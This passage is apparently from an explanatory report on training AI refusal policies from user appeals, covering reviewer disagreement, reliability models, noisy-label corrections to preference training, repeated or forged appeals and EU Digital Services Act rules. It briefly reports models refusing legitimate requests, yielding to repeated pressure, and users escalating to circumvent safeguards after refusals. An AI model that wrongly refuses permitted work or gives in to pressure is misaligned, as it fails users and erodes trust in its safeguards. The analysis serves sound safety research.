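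*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2024) examined two datasets in which several people compared the same pairs of responses. The labellers clearly disagreed on about 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. Most of these disagreements came from vague prompts or from taste, such as how long an answer should be, rather than from carelessness. Whether to comply or refuse played a part in 4–5% of the disagreements, and in one dataset 20% involved two different ways of refusing. These labellers were mostly following their own preferences, so reviewers who apply a written rule should disagree less about style.

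A company can often find out why reviewers disagreed by asking them to decide again. A reviewer who made a mistake will usually decide differently if the same appeal comes back a month later. If the rule was unclear, the disagreements cluster around one clause and mostly stop once someone rewrites it. If the reviewers have different values, the disagreements continue after the rewrite, and the same reviewers keep taking the same side.

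Oesterling and colleagues look for such patterns without asking anyone. They fit a simple model to each labeller's past labels to estimate which of 483 concepts, such as ammunition, lead that person to call a text unsafe. These models predicted the labels of AI annotators with over 80% accuracy. The models can show that two reviewers treat weapons differently, but not always why. The researchers also concede that clarifying a rule often means choosing between values anyway.

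### Estimating each reviewer's reliability

When slips are the main problem, a company can do better than counting votes, because some reviewers slip more than others. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating each person's reliability without an answer key, using only cases that several people judged separately.

In this invented example, reviewers A, B and C each decided the same 20 appeals. An appeal is valid if the refusal was wrong. The last two columns give the estimated probability that an appeal is valid.

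| A | B | C | Appeals | Majority | After one round | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | Grant | Grant | 4 | Valid | 99% | 97% |
| Grant | Grant | Deny | 1 | Valid | 94% | 85% |
| Grant | Deny | Grant | 1 | Valid | 67% | 21% |
| Deny | Grant | Grant | 1 | Valid | 67% | 21% |
| Grant | Deny | Deny | 1 | Invalid | 18% | 5% |
| Deny | Grant | Deny | 1 | Invalid | 18% | 5% |
| Deny | Deny | Grant | 5 | Invalid | 3% | Under 1% |
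| Deny | Deny | Deny | 6 | Invalid | Under 1% | Under 1% |

The method has four steps:

1. Take the majority decision as a first guess. Seven appeals are valid and 13 are invalid.
2. Compare each reviewer with that guess. All three granted six of the seven valid appeals. A and B each granted one of the 13 invalid ones, while C granted five.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability that each appeal is valid.
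4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, counting an appeal with a probability of 67% as 0.67 of a valid one, until the numbers stop changing.

For step 3, let $\pi$ be the share of appeals that are valid, $s_j$ the share of valid appeals that reviewer $j$ grants, and $f_j$ the share of invalid appeals that they grant. The odds that an appeal is valid are

$$\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \prod_{j \text{ grants}} \frac{s_j}{f_j} \times \prod_{j \text{ denies}} \frac{1-s_j}{1-f_j}$$

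where $\prod$ means multiplying together the terms for all the reviewers concerned. In the first round, a grant by A multiplies the odds by 11.1, but a grant by C multiplies them by only 2.2, because C grants so many invalid appeals. If A and C grant and B denies, the odds are 7/13 × 11.1 × 0.155 × 2.2, or about 2.1, which is a probability of 67%.

The method's final estimate is that 26% of the appeals are valid. It estimates that A and B grant 95% of valid appeals and 14% of invalid ones, while C grants 82% of valid appeals and 45% of invalid ones. The method now overrules the majority on the two appeals that C and one other reviewer granted. With only 20 appeals, one different decision could change these estimates a lot.

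A more serious weakness is that the method assumes reviewers' errors are independent given the true answer, as *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) explains. If A and B learned the same wrong reading of the rule from the same trainer, their agreement makes them both look reliable and makes C, who read it correctly, look unreliable. A reviewer with unusual values also gets a low reliability score. A company can reduce the problem of shared errors by including appeals whose answers it has established by other means. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) did this for two AI classifiers, starting the estimates from 400 human judgments.

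The basic method also ignores how hard each case is. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes an extension called GLAD, which estimates the difficulty of each case along with the ability of each reviewer.

### Training on labels that may be wrong

If each appeal gets only one reviewer, the company has no overlapping judgments to compare. The developer then has to train on the labels knowing that some of them point the wrong way. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, worked out an early correction for this. They assumed that a fixed share of labels, here called $\rho$ (rho), is flipped at random. Let $\Delta$ be the model's score for response $a$ minus its score for response $b$. The probability that the recorded label prefers $a$ is then

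$$P_\rho(a \succ b) = (1-\rho)\,\sigma(\Delta) + \rho\,\sigma(-\Delta)$$

The first term covers labels that report the true preference for $a$, and the second covers true preferences for $b$ that got flipped.

Training normally minimises a loss, $L(a,b) = -\log \sigma(\Delta)$, which is small when the model scores the preferred response $a$ well above $b$. Robust DPO replaces it with

$$\hat L(a,b) = \frac{(1-\rho)\,L(a,b) - \rho\,L(b,a)}{1-2\rho}$$

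At a flip rate of 10%, this is $1.125\,L(a,b) - 0.125\,L(b,a)$. The formula doesn't identify which labels are wrong, but the errors cancel on average. Suppose $a$ really is better. The label is right with probability $1-\rho$ and reversed with probability $\rho$. Averaging the corrected loss over both possibilities, the terms in $L(b,a)$ cancel and the terms in $L(a,b)$ add up to

$$\frac{(1-\rho)^2-\rho^2}{1-2\rho}\,L(a,b) = L(a,b)$$

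which is the loss that a correct label would have given. The price is more data, by a factor of roughly $1/(1-2\rho)^2$. That is about 1.6 times as much at a flip rate of 10% and 25 times as much at 40%.

Chowdhury and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels in a task where a small model wrote positive film reviews. With the flipped labels, the average reward was 0.88 for ordinary DPO and 0.99 for robust DPO, the same as for ordinary DPO with clean labels.

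The correction needs the right flip rate. If the developer assumes a rate $e$ when the true rate is $\rho$, the average loss still includes $L(b,a)$ multiplied by $(\rho-e)/(1-2e)$. If $e$ is too low, the model is still trained partly on the reversed preference, while if it is too high, the multiplier becomes negative, which on clear-cut pairs rewards the model for pushing the two scores apart without limit. In simulations in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026), robust DPO had a relative error of 0.445 when no labels were flipped, compared with 0.162 for ordinary DPO.

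A single rate also fails when reviewers deny valid appeals more or less often than they grant invalid ones. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 appeals are valid, and that reviewers grant 80 of these and 45 of the 900 invalid ones. They have made 65 mistakes, so the overall flip rate is 6.5%. Correcting the 12.5% of appeals they granted by this single rate gives

$$\frac{0.125-0.065}{1-2\times 0.065} \approx 6.9\%$$

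as the share of valid appeals, although the true share is 10%. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels*, use a flipping model with a rate for each direction. Reversing it for these appeals gives (0.125 − 0.05)/(1 − 0.2 − 0.05), which is exactly 10%. If the reviewers were instead lenient, granting 95% of valid appeals and 20% of invalid ones, the single-rate correction would give about 14%, and the model would learn to comply too readily.

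Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* that two different flip rates have the same effect on the overall loss as one averaged rate when the order of the two responses is arbitrary. This is because swapping the responses swaps the label. The result doesn't carry over directly to appeals, where one response helps and the other refuses, and shuffling their order doesn't hide which is which. Their method doesn't require knowing the flip rate, but it is designed only to rank the responses correctly. If harmful answers are much worse than false refusals, the developer also needs to know how likely it is that helping was right.

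Another option is to estimate which labels are wrong. Luo and colleagues reduce the weight of a label, or reverse it, when the partly trained model strongly contradicts it. In their language model tests, performance stayed steady with this method as the flip rate rose from 10% to 30%, while performance with robust DPO declined even though it had the true flip rate. But the method caught only about 30% of the flipped labels, and at most half of the labels it flagged were flipped.

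Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on how reliably any test can detect that a single label was flipped. If two responses differ by two points in true score, even a perfect test that is given this gap will misjudge whether the label was flipped 12% of the time, assuming flips are as common as correct labels. If the scores are equal, the test does no better than chance. Contested appeals are mostly close cases. They are also cases where the model refused and the reviewer said it should have helped, so a method that treats labels as suspect when they contradict the model will treat correct overturns as suspect too.

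### CleanRM: a few trusted judgments

*CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates two flip rates for each example by comparing many noisy labels with a few clean ones. Each label marks one response as good (1) or bad (0), which fits appeals better than preference pairs do. For a given example, $\mu$ is the chance that a good response is labeled bad, and $\nu$ is the chance that a bad response is labeled good.

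First, a small network predicts $\mu$ and $\nu$ for each example from a language model's internal representation of the text. A formula then turns each noisy label $t$ into an estimate of the true one:

$$\hat t = \frac{t-\nu}{1-\mu-\nu}$$

With $\mu$ at 20% and $\nu$ at 5%, a good mark becomes 1.27 and a bad mark becomes −0.07. These values average out correctly over many examples, although neither is a possible label. Next, the method uses optimal transport to match the corrected examples with the clean ones so that the total difference between their texts and labels is as small as possible. The network adjusts its flip rates to reduce this total. Finally, the developer trains a reward model with a corrected loss like that of robust DPO, but with these individual rates.

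Pan and colleagues tested the method on three public datasets. They kept 5% of the training labels clean and flipped some of the others, with a different probability for each example. The table shows $R^2$, the share of the variation in clean test labels that the reward model's scores explained. A negative value means the scores predicted the labels worse than always guessing the average would. TrainRef was the strongest of the 20 competing methods by this measure.

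| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| CleanRM with one flip rate for everything | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| TrainRef | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Individual flip rates clearly helped, but CleanRM wasn't best by every measure. Some competing methods had a lower mean absolute error on every dataset.

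Language models trained with CleanRM's reward model also became safer. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, Qwen3-8B's safety score was 0.794, compared with 0.665 without correction. But the AI judge counted every refusal as safe, and all three safety tests used prompts meant to draw out harmful answers. A model that refused everything would have scored perfectly, so these results don't show what happened to false refusals.

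The researchers also simulated the flips, and they called a label "clean" if they hadn't flipped it. In UltraFeedback, the original scores came from GPT-4. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that trusted labels can be expensive in some fields. For appeals, the trusted sample would also have to resemble the other appeals. If experts re-examined only the appeals that caused public controversy, the network could learn the wrong flip rates for ordinary ones.

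Pan and colleagues illustrate noisy feedback with two decent replies, one practical and one comforting. They say neither quality always matters more, but they treat the practical reply as truly better and a preference for the comforting one as noise. Correcting this "noise" would replace one set of values with another.

### Keeping the disagreement

Other researchers keep a record of who disagreed. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) train a model to predict how each labeller would judge a new case. The developer then decides who should be on the jury, for example by reserving a number of seats for a particular group. The system repeatedly draws jurors who fit, predicts their verdicts and combines the results. An AI company could reserve some seats for security researchers and others for victims of hacking. It would have to choose the proportions openly, whereas in an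 ordinary majority vote they depend on whom it happened to hire.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) shows that ordinary preference learning also combines people's views by a hidden voting rule, the Borda count, which ranks an option by how often it beats the alternatives across all voters. The paper proposes predicting a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single score. Suppose all reviewers mildly favour helping with one request, while most strongly favour helping with another and a few are strongly opposed. The two may have the same average score, but the second will have a wider range. In the experiments, this approach made chatbots less vulnerable to attempts to get around their safeguards.

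Zhang and colleagues developed the idea further with data from real disagreements. They found that ordinary reward models favoured one response about as firmly when people were divided as when they agreed, even when trained on every labeller's vote. Their distributional models scored 0.16 higher at telling divided cases from agreed ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They also found that AI judges penalised models for refusing unsafe prompts or asking for clarification when people disagreed. A developer who uses such a judge to check a new refusal policy could therefore get a misleading result.

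Work in 2026, including Oesterling and colleagues' models of individual labellers, has extended this approach to how people judge harm. *PluriHarms* (2026) introduces a benchmark for the full range of human judgments about AI harm, and notes that earlier datasets collected ratings from varied people but didn't seek out cases likely to divide them. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of the field, separates systematic variation, which a model can learn, from random variation. Modelling individual reviewers therefore won't help with slips, which are random.

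The chatbot still has to decide how to answer the television owner, and a prediction that 70% of reviewers would help doesn't determine whether 70% is enough to justify helping.

### How much two or three grants prove

If the rule is clear and the main worry is reviewers' mistakes, the company can ask more reviewers to judge the appeal. Suppose that 10% of appealed refusals were wrong, and that reviewers grant 80% of valid appeals and 5% of invalid ones. Among 1,000 appeals, a single reviewer would grant 80 valid ones and 45 invalid ones. The refusal would therefore be wrong in 64% of the granted appeals, and the rest would be false grants, in which the refusal was correct.

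In the formula for combining reviewers, each grant multiplies the odds by 80/5, or 16. The odds start at 1 to 9, so the probability is 64% after one grant, 97% after two and 99.8% after three. If two reviewers grant an appeal and a third denies it, the probability is 86%. A majority vote would give that appeal the same label as one that all three granted.

These figures hold only if the reviewers err independently. Suppose instead that every reviewer mistakenly grants the same 1% of invalid appeals, perhaps because those appeals use a technical term that the whole team misunderstands. Each reviewer still grants 5% of invalid appeals overall, so their individual records don't reveal the shared error.

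| Unanimous grants | Independent errors | 1% of invalid appeals fool everyone |
|---|---|---|
| One | 64% | 64% |
| Two | 97% | 86% |
| Three | 99.8% | 85% |

When reviewers share the blind spot, a third grant slightly lowers the probability that the appeal is valid, because an invalid appeal that fools everyone is certain to get the third grant, while a valid one has only an 80% chance. Adding reviewers from the same team can't fix this, so the company needs reviewers with different training or an outside expert.

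The company also has to set the number of reviews in advance, because the calculation no longer applies if an appellant can keep filing until enough reviewers agree.

### How sure is sure enough?

The answer depends on what each mistake costs. As with the firmware request that 1,000 people sent, helping is the better lesson only if $p/(1-p) > k$. Here $p$ is the probability that the refusal was wrong, and a harmful answer costs $k$ times as much as a false refusal. Rearranged, the condition gives a threshold for $p$:

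$$p > \frac{k}{k+1}$$

If a harmful answer is 50 times as bad as a false refusal, $p$ has to exceed 50/51, or about 98%. It takes three independent grants to reach that. But if the reviewers share a blind spot that affects 1% of invalid appeals, even three unanimous grants leave $p$ well below the threshold. They would be enough only if fewer than about one in a thousand invalid appeals fooled all three reviewers.

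The cost ratio is a value judgment, and it should vary with the subject. A ratio of 5, which gives a threshold of 83%, might be reasonable for a request to write an insulting poem. A ratio of 1,000 for help with a dangerous virus would raise the threshold to 99.9%, and three grants would no longer be enough.

A high threshold also loses good labels. If each reviewer grants 80% of valid appeals, all three will grant only 51% of them, so almost half of the wrong refusals would produce no label. A fourth reviewer can recover some of these, since three independent grants and one denial still give a 99% probability that the appeal is valid.

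### Blind second review

In a blind second review, the second reviewer gets the same request, evidence and version of the rule as the first but doesn't see the first decision. They also shouldn't see how often the user has complained or whether the case is in the news, since neither shows whether the refusal was right.

Suppose the second reviewer can see the first decision and copies it half the time. If both reviewers grant the appeal, it is then only 75% likely that the refusal was wrong, compared with 97% when the reviews are independent. An AI's draft verdict could have a similar effect if both reviewers see it. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025) examines this problem in video labelling, where annotators increasingly start from an AI's suggestions.

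Blind review stops the two reviewers from copying each other, but it doesn't remove mistakes that both learned in the same training. To find those mistakes, the company can mix in appeals that outside experts have already decided, without telling the reviewers which ones they are. The company can also use these appeals to estimate directly how many valid and invalid appeals each reviewer grants.

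Some denials need a second review as well. If only grants get one, the company will catch false grants but never find the valid appeals that its reviewers turned down. Checking every denial would be expensive. With the rates above, the refusal was wrong in only about 2% of denied appeals, so a random sample should be enough.

### When to give no label

An appeal that only one reviewer granted has a 64% chance of being valid. That is too low to train the model to comply if a harmful answer is 50 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. But the refusal was probably wrong, so labelling it correct would also be a mistake. The developer can abstain, leaving the case out of training until there is better evidence. In Luo and colleagues' method, a label with a weight of one half has the same effect, because it doesn't push the model in either direction.

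If a safety classifier estimates probabilities, the developer can instead train it with 64% as the target and account for how serious the harm would be when setting the cut-off for blocking. A chatbot trained directly on preferences has no separate cut-off to adjust, so abstaining is safer.

The next step depends on why the reviewers disagreed. If a reviewer may have made a mistake, another independent review may settle the label. If the rule is unclear, the company should hold back every appeal that depends on the unclear clause, rewrite the clause, and decide those appeals again. If the reviewers hold different values, more votes won't produce a correct answer. Whoever is responsible for the policy can choose an answer and record it as a choice, or let users set their own limit where only they bear the consequences.

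Abstaining too often means the model learns little about the borderline requests where false refusals are most common. Developers should also keep disputed cases in the data they use for measurement, marked as unresolved. If they drop them, only the easy cases remain, and the model's refusals will look more accurate than they are.

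## Repeated and manipulative appeals

If users can appeal again after every denial, they can keep appealing until one reviewer agrees with them. A developer who trains on the last decision then gets a label that depends partly on how long the user kept trying.

Persistence means contesting the same refusal again after a denial, with or without new wording. Manipulation means trying to win by something other than the merits, such as a false claim, a forged document or a threat. Either can occur without the other. The television owner might appeal four times because three reviewers opened the wrong file, while someone else might win on the first attempt with a forged receipt. A limit on refiling would stop the owner but not the forger. To catch forgers, the company has to check evidence, for example by verifying the receipts in a random sample of granted appeals.

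### Is persistence evidence of a valid claim?

Repeated appeals could be evidence that a refusal was wrong. People who know their request was legitimate have more reason to expect the next reviewer to agree, and they often have real work that depends on the answer. Someone who knows the request broke the rules may give up after one denial.

But persistence also reflects how badly people want the answer and how much time they have, and a fraudster may want it more than a hobbyist. A denied appeal is also evidence that the refusal was correct. With the rates used earlier (10% of appealed refusals are wrong, and reviewers grant 80% of valid appeals and 5% of invalid ones), a refusal that one reviewer has upheld has only a 2.3% chance of being wrong. If people with valid appeals are twice as likely to file again, the chance rises to about 4.5% among refiled appeals. They would have to be almost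 five times as likely to file again for a refiled appeal to have the same chance of being valid as a new one.

In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) presents some of the best evidence on what people do after a refusal. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same model sometimes refuses one prompt and answers a nearly identical one. Kireyev treated this as a natural experiment and used public logs of real conversations to compare how often users sent another message after a refusal and after an answer, adjusting for the prompt's content and risk. The study covered 15 models, some in two sets of conversations, and 13 combinations of model and conversation set had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of these, a refusal cut the share of users who continued by 3 to 17 percentage points, and in the other six it had no clear effect.

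Refusals drive some people away, and those people presumably won't appeal. An AI judge sorted the 3,046 messages from users who stayed after a refusal. Of the non-empty messages, 58% retried or rephrased the refused request, and another 20% escalated to trying to get around the safeguards. Only 6.5% of messages sent after an answer tried to do that.

Kireyev calls this mostly "renewed pressure on the refused request". That seems right for the 20% but too harsh for many of the 58%, since Anthropic advises blocked users to edit their message and try again. People also commonly repeat or refine a request after getting an answer. The study doesn't establish which requests were legitimate, so it can't show whether the persistent users were more often right.

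For GPT-3.5 Turbo, refusals appeared to make users 8 percentage points more likely to continue, although the margin of error included zero. When Kireyev compared only conversations from different users, the estimate shrank to about 2 points. Most of the apparent effect came from people who kept retrying. In an appeals log, a few such people could look like widespread demand.

GPT-4o's refusals seemed to put off ordinary users more than people with risky requests, with a loss of 7.6 points in general traffic and 2.9 in a sample chosen for riskier prompts. The estimates for GPT-4o mini showed the opposite pattern, though neither was distinguishable from zero. Most of the models are now old, and Kireyev warns that the users of these research-oriented sites were disproportionately enthusiasts and testers.

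If a model can refuse or answer an identical request by chance, a successful retry doesn't show that the refusal was wrong. Models can also yield to pressure within a conversation, so an answer after repeated asking isn't evidence of a mistake either.

### What happens with ten fresh reviews

Suppose each new appeal gets a fresh review by someone who knows nothing about the earlier ones. If reviewers grant an invalid appeal with probability $f$, and their errors are independent, the chance of at least one grant in $n$ reviews is

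$$1-(1-f)^n$$

With a false-grant rate of 5%, the chance of at least one false grant in ten reviews is $1-0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. The table uses the same rates as before and assumes that everyone keeps filing until they win or reach the limit.

| Reviews allowed | Valid appeals that win | Invalid appeals that win | Winning appeals that are valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 5% | 64% |
| 2 | 96% | 10% | 52% |
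| 3 | 99% | 14% | 44% |
| 5 | Over 99.9% | 23% | 33% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 40% | 22% |

A second review helps honest appellants a lot, but they gain almost nothing from reviews after the third. People with invalid appeals keep winning more often as reviews continue, and by the tenth, nearly four in five granted appeals are invalid.

Reviewers make some of the same mistakes, so ten identical appeals would probably win an approval less often than they would if reviewers erred independently. But users who reword each appeal give reviewers new chances to make mistakes, and those users learn which wording works. If the company's log keeps only the last decision, the earlier denials are lost and the model trains on the version that was finally approved.

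### Finality rules and their costs

One remedy is to open a single case for each refused request and attach every later appeal to it. The case can then produce at most one label, however often the user appeals, although this won't stop coordinated appeals from many accounts. Honest users also lose the chance to start again, so someone who wrote a confused first appeal, perhaps in a second language, has to correct it rather than submit a new one.

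A reworded request leads to a new refusal, so the company also has to merge requests for the same thing. Software can score how similar two texts are, but texts with a high score can still differ in ways that matter. Kireyev's matching paired a prompt for something bad to say when cursing at neighbours with one for something harmful to say when destroying someone's house. The pair scored 0.90 for similarity, where 1 means identical. That may be close enough for a statistical comparison, but a reviewer could reasonably treat the two requests differently.

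Software that merges repeated appeals could also match a request to read a television's firmware with a request to find a security flaw in it. If the two were merged, an owner who had narrowed the request to something the rules allow would be denied because the broader request was. Software can suggest merges, but a person should confirm them.

Carrying earlier denials forward means counting them when the company decides how much to trust a later grant. With the rates above, the chance that the refusal was wrong is 27% after one denial followed by a grant, and 7% after two denials followed by a grant. The new review should still be blind, and the company can combine the decisions afterwards.

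This disadvantages honest people whose first reviewer made a mistake, since they need extra grants to make up for it. Denials should also carry forward only while the evidence and the rule stay the same, because the denial of an appeal that lacked a receipt is weak evidence against a later appeal that includes one.

A stricter policy is to reopen a case only on new evidence, meaning a fact that the earlier reviewer didn't have and that could change the result under the rule. Similarly, under Article 21 of the Digital Services Act (Council of the EU, 2022), a platform may refuse to engage with an outside settlement body if a dispute over the same content and the same grounds has already been resolved.

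This does the most harm to people who sent complete evidence the first time but whose reviewer misread it, because they have nothing new to send. Others can't get the evidence at all, such as an owner who bought the television second-hand for cash.

Among 1,000 appeals, reviewers would wrongly deny 20 of the 100 valid ones. Allowing everyone one second review without new evidence would reverse 16 of those denials but add about 43 false grants. That may be acceptable as a remedy where the possible harm is small, but the developer should still wait for more agreement before using any of these grants as labels.

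Blind review already hides the number of appeals from the reviewer. The company can also hide their tone by summarising each appeal without the pleading or insults. However, angry or pleading passages often contain facts too, and a summary might omit them. For example, a nurse who writes angrily that a patient is waiting has also explained why the request is urgent. Appellants may also feel that nobody has listened to them.

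### The AppealMod experiment

Another approach is to make appealing take more effort. Atreja, Im and colleagues (2023) tested this in *AppealMod* with the volunteer moderators of r/pics, a photo-sharing community on Reddit with over 29 million members. Users there could appeal a ban with a single sentence, and the moderators then had to search the user's history and ask questions.

The researchers built a bot that sent appellants a form. The form asked them to copy the reason for the ban, explain the rule in their own words, describe what they had done, and say whether they would act differently in future. They also had to pick out which of five comments the community would allow. The bot hid their messages from the moderators until they completed the form.

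For four months in 2022, the researchers randomly assigned people appealing permanent bans to the normal process or the form, without telling them about the experiment, which covered 880 appeals.

| | Normal process (control) | Extra questions (treatment) |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals | 438 | 442 |
| Seen by moderators | 438 | 131 |
| Answered by moderators | 263 | 105 |
| Toxic appeals seen by moderators | 58 | 5 |
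| Granted | 48 | 42 |

About 70% of the people who got the form abandoned their appeals, even though the median time to complete it was under five minutes. Yet moderators granted nearly as many appeals in that group, 9.5% compared with 11.0%, and the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.547).

The form may still have kept some users from winning an appeal. With only 90 grants in total, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 41% fewer grants with the form to 28% more. The totals could also be similar because the form led some deserving users to quit but helped others win by showing them what the moderators wanted to know.

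There is better evidence that the form tended to screen out users whose appeals were less likely to succeed. Atreja and colleagues trained a model on 6,543 earlier appeals to predict from the opening message whether an appeal would succeed. In the experiment, the odds that a user finished the form were 40% higher with a ten-point increase in the predicted chance of success.

But the prediction reflects what the moderators had rewarded before. The moderators told the researchers they favoured users who apologised and showed that they understood the rules. A user who had broken no rule might struggle to say how they would behave differently. Many grants therefore forgave the user and don't show that the ban was a mistake, so they would make poor training labels.

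Atreja and colleagues' data don't establish their claim that the users who abandoned the form were "either insincere in their appeals or toxic in their comments". Of those 311 users, 259 had sent an opening message that the toxicity software didn't flag, and the researchers didn't measure sincerity directly. They acknowledge that people whose first language isn't English may have found the form harder, but they collected no demographic data to check.

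The form also raised the overturn rate without changing the bans. Moderators granted 32% of the appeals they saw from the form group and 11% of those from the control group. Someone who saw only these percentages might conclude that the moderators had become much worse at deciding whom to ban.

### When friction selects well

Whom a hurdle stops depends on what it costs different people to clear it. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, analyse this as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule $f$ that accepts people (+1) or rejects them (−1) based on their features. Contestant starts with features $x$ and can change them to $y$ at a cost $c(x,y)$, for a payoff of

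$$f(y)-c(x,y)$$

Contestant gains 2 by going from rejection to acceptance, so it changes its features only if the change costs less than 2. Jury succeeds when its decision on the changed features is correct for the original ones.

Their example is a school that admits children based on the number of books at home, because that number predicts success at school. Once parents know this, they can buy an attic full of books that nobody reads. When costs are this simple, so that going from 50 books to 100 means paying for 50 books, Hardt and colleagues show how to learn a rule close to the best possible one. Roughly, the school should expect parents to buy books and raise the number it requires. This protects its accuracy, but an honest family may then have to buy books to get what it already deserved, an expense that Jury's payoff doesn't include.

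The features of an appeal are its text and attachments. Anyone can write "I own this television" in a few seconds, whether or not it is true. A receipt is better evidence because an owner can look for the original, while anyone else has to forge one.

Hardt's Contestant knows that the change will work, but appellants usually don't. An appellant will clear a hurdle if

$$pV>c$$

where $p$ is the chance of winning, $V$ is what winning is worth to them and $c$ is the cost of the hurdle. If everyone has the same chance and the same stake, friction selects for valid appeals only if it costs honest people less. When chances and stakes differ, the cost has to be lower for honest people relative to their expected gain, $pV$.

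A five-minute form can deter invalid appeals without deterring valid ones. Suppose a television owner with a valid appeal would spend up to 20 minutes to get the help and has an 80% chance of winning. Appealing is worth 16 minutes to the owner, who fills in the form. Someone with an invalid appeal who values the help equally but has a 5% chance of winning would spend only one minute, and so gives up.

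Now suppose the owner needs 25 minutes to fill in the form because it is in a foreign language, and the other person plans to sell hacked firmware and would spend ten hours to get help. The owner gives up, but the seller files because a 5% chance of getting help is worth 30 minutes to them, so the form now screens out the wrong person.

These costs also change over time, partly because of the company's own decisions. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh, 2026) gives the example of American colleges that made entrance tests optional. Demand for test preparation fell, and applicants spent more on essay coaching and extracurricular activities. In simulations based partly on admissions data, a rule designed to account for such shifts was somewhat less accurate at first but did better overall.

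If written explanations win appeals, people will share examples, and writing one will take less effort. It probably takes much less already, since a chatbot can fill in a form like AppealMod's in seconds. A company can check whether its form still selects for appeals with merit by letting a small random group of appellants skip it, as the researchers did on r/pics, and having the same reviewers judge both groups' appeals on the merits.

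### How much a denial should explain

A good explanation of a refusal makes the next appeal easier, both for honest users, who learn which fact was missing, and for manipulators, who learn what to invent. The dispute over Fable 5's hidden safeguards involved the same trade-off.

Companies that keep their rules secret may overestimate how well this works. Hardt and colleagues point out that information leaks out and that outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions, although they accept that secrecy may sometimes be necessary. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) shows that hiding a rule can even increase the decision-maker's mistakes.

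In their model, people arrive one at a time and can change their features within limits. If they can see the current rule and no change would get them accepted, they leave their features alone, and the decision-maker sees their true features. If the rule is hidden, they guess from past rules and may make pointless changes. The resulting application could have come from several starting points, so the decision-maker learns less from each case.

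In some situations, the number of mistakes can grow by a factor of $k$, the largest number of different starting points that can end up looking the same. In others, it can grow by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1 and is higher the longer people remember old rules. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, there can be ten times as many mistakes.

These are worst-case results from a model in which some rule would classify everyone correctly and the decision-maker learns the right answer after every case. Companies that handle appeals rarely learn the right answer, and their users see scattered decisions, not complete past rules. The work is a good reason not to assume that secrecy helps, but it doesn't measure how much secrecy would hurt an AI company.

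Shao and colleagues also mention options between full disclosure and secrecy, such as telling people what change would have led to acceptance. Whether that is safe depends on how easily people can fake the change. For example, "We would need proof that you own this device" helps an owner more than a liar, while "We would have agreed if you had said you own it" tells both of them what to say to get accepted. A denial can therefore include the rule and any missing fact that is hard to fake, and leave out the classifier's score and the words that triggered it.

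Article 17 of the Digital Services Act requires a similar amount of explanation when a platform removes a post or closes an account. The platform must state the facts it relied on, the rule it applied, why the content broke that rule, and how to seek redress. The requirement doesn't cover deceptive, high-volume commercial content, so that spammers don't learn how to avoid removal.

Users may miss even a clear reason. In AppealMod's pilot, 11 of the 34 people who completed the form said they didn't know why they had been banned, although the reason was in the ban message. The researchers then changed the form to begin by asking users to copy out that reason.

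### Suspending people who misuse appeals

Article 23 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to warn people who frequently submit "manifestly unfounded" complaints and, if they continue, to stop processing their complaints for a reasonable period. The platform must judge each case individually, considering all the relevant facts it has.

Under this rule, a person can be suspended only for frequently filing manifestly unfounded complaints. Losing ten arguable appeals doesn't meet that standard, and neither does filing one absurd complaint. A suspension pauses the person's complaints but not their use of the service. The Act may not apply to AI refusals, but an AI company could adopt the same rule. The company should count rephrased versions of a request as one, so that five attempts to explain one problem don't look like five unfounded complaints.

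Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) describes how the company applies the article to legal notices, which are requests to remove allegedly illegal content. People who keep filing manifestly unfounded notices typically get a written warning. If they continue, then for up to six months Google closes their notices without assessing them. It suspended 67 users this way in the first half of 2025, and they could appeal the suspension by post. Google also closes appeals without assessing them when a user repeatedly files unfounded ones.

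Platforms suspend far more people over appeals than over notices. For the second half of 2025, Maynard counts about 1.65 million suspensions for unfounded appeals, 1.5 million of them by YouTube, and 438 for unfounded notices. If every user YouTube suspended had filed five unfounded appeals, those would total about 7.5 million, but YouTube decided only 7.0 million appeals of any kind in those months. It may be leaving out appeals that it closed unread, or it may suspend people after very few unfounded ones, but the totals don't show which.

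While a suspension lasts, the user can't get a mistaken decision corrected, and the mistake won't appear in the appeal records. If the company closes a complaint without reading it and logs it as an upheld refusal, the developer will train the model on a decision that nobody made.

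## Training on user approval and poisoned feedback

User ratings are free and arrive in huge numbers, while a developer has to pay someone to review each appeal. The developer might therefore skip the review and train on the ratings. But most users want the answer they asked for, so even without an attacker, their approval can push a model towards giving answers the rules forbid.

### How users rate refusals

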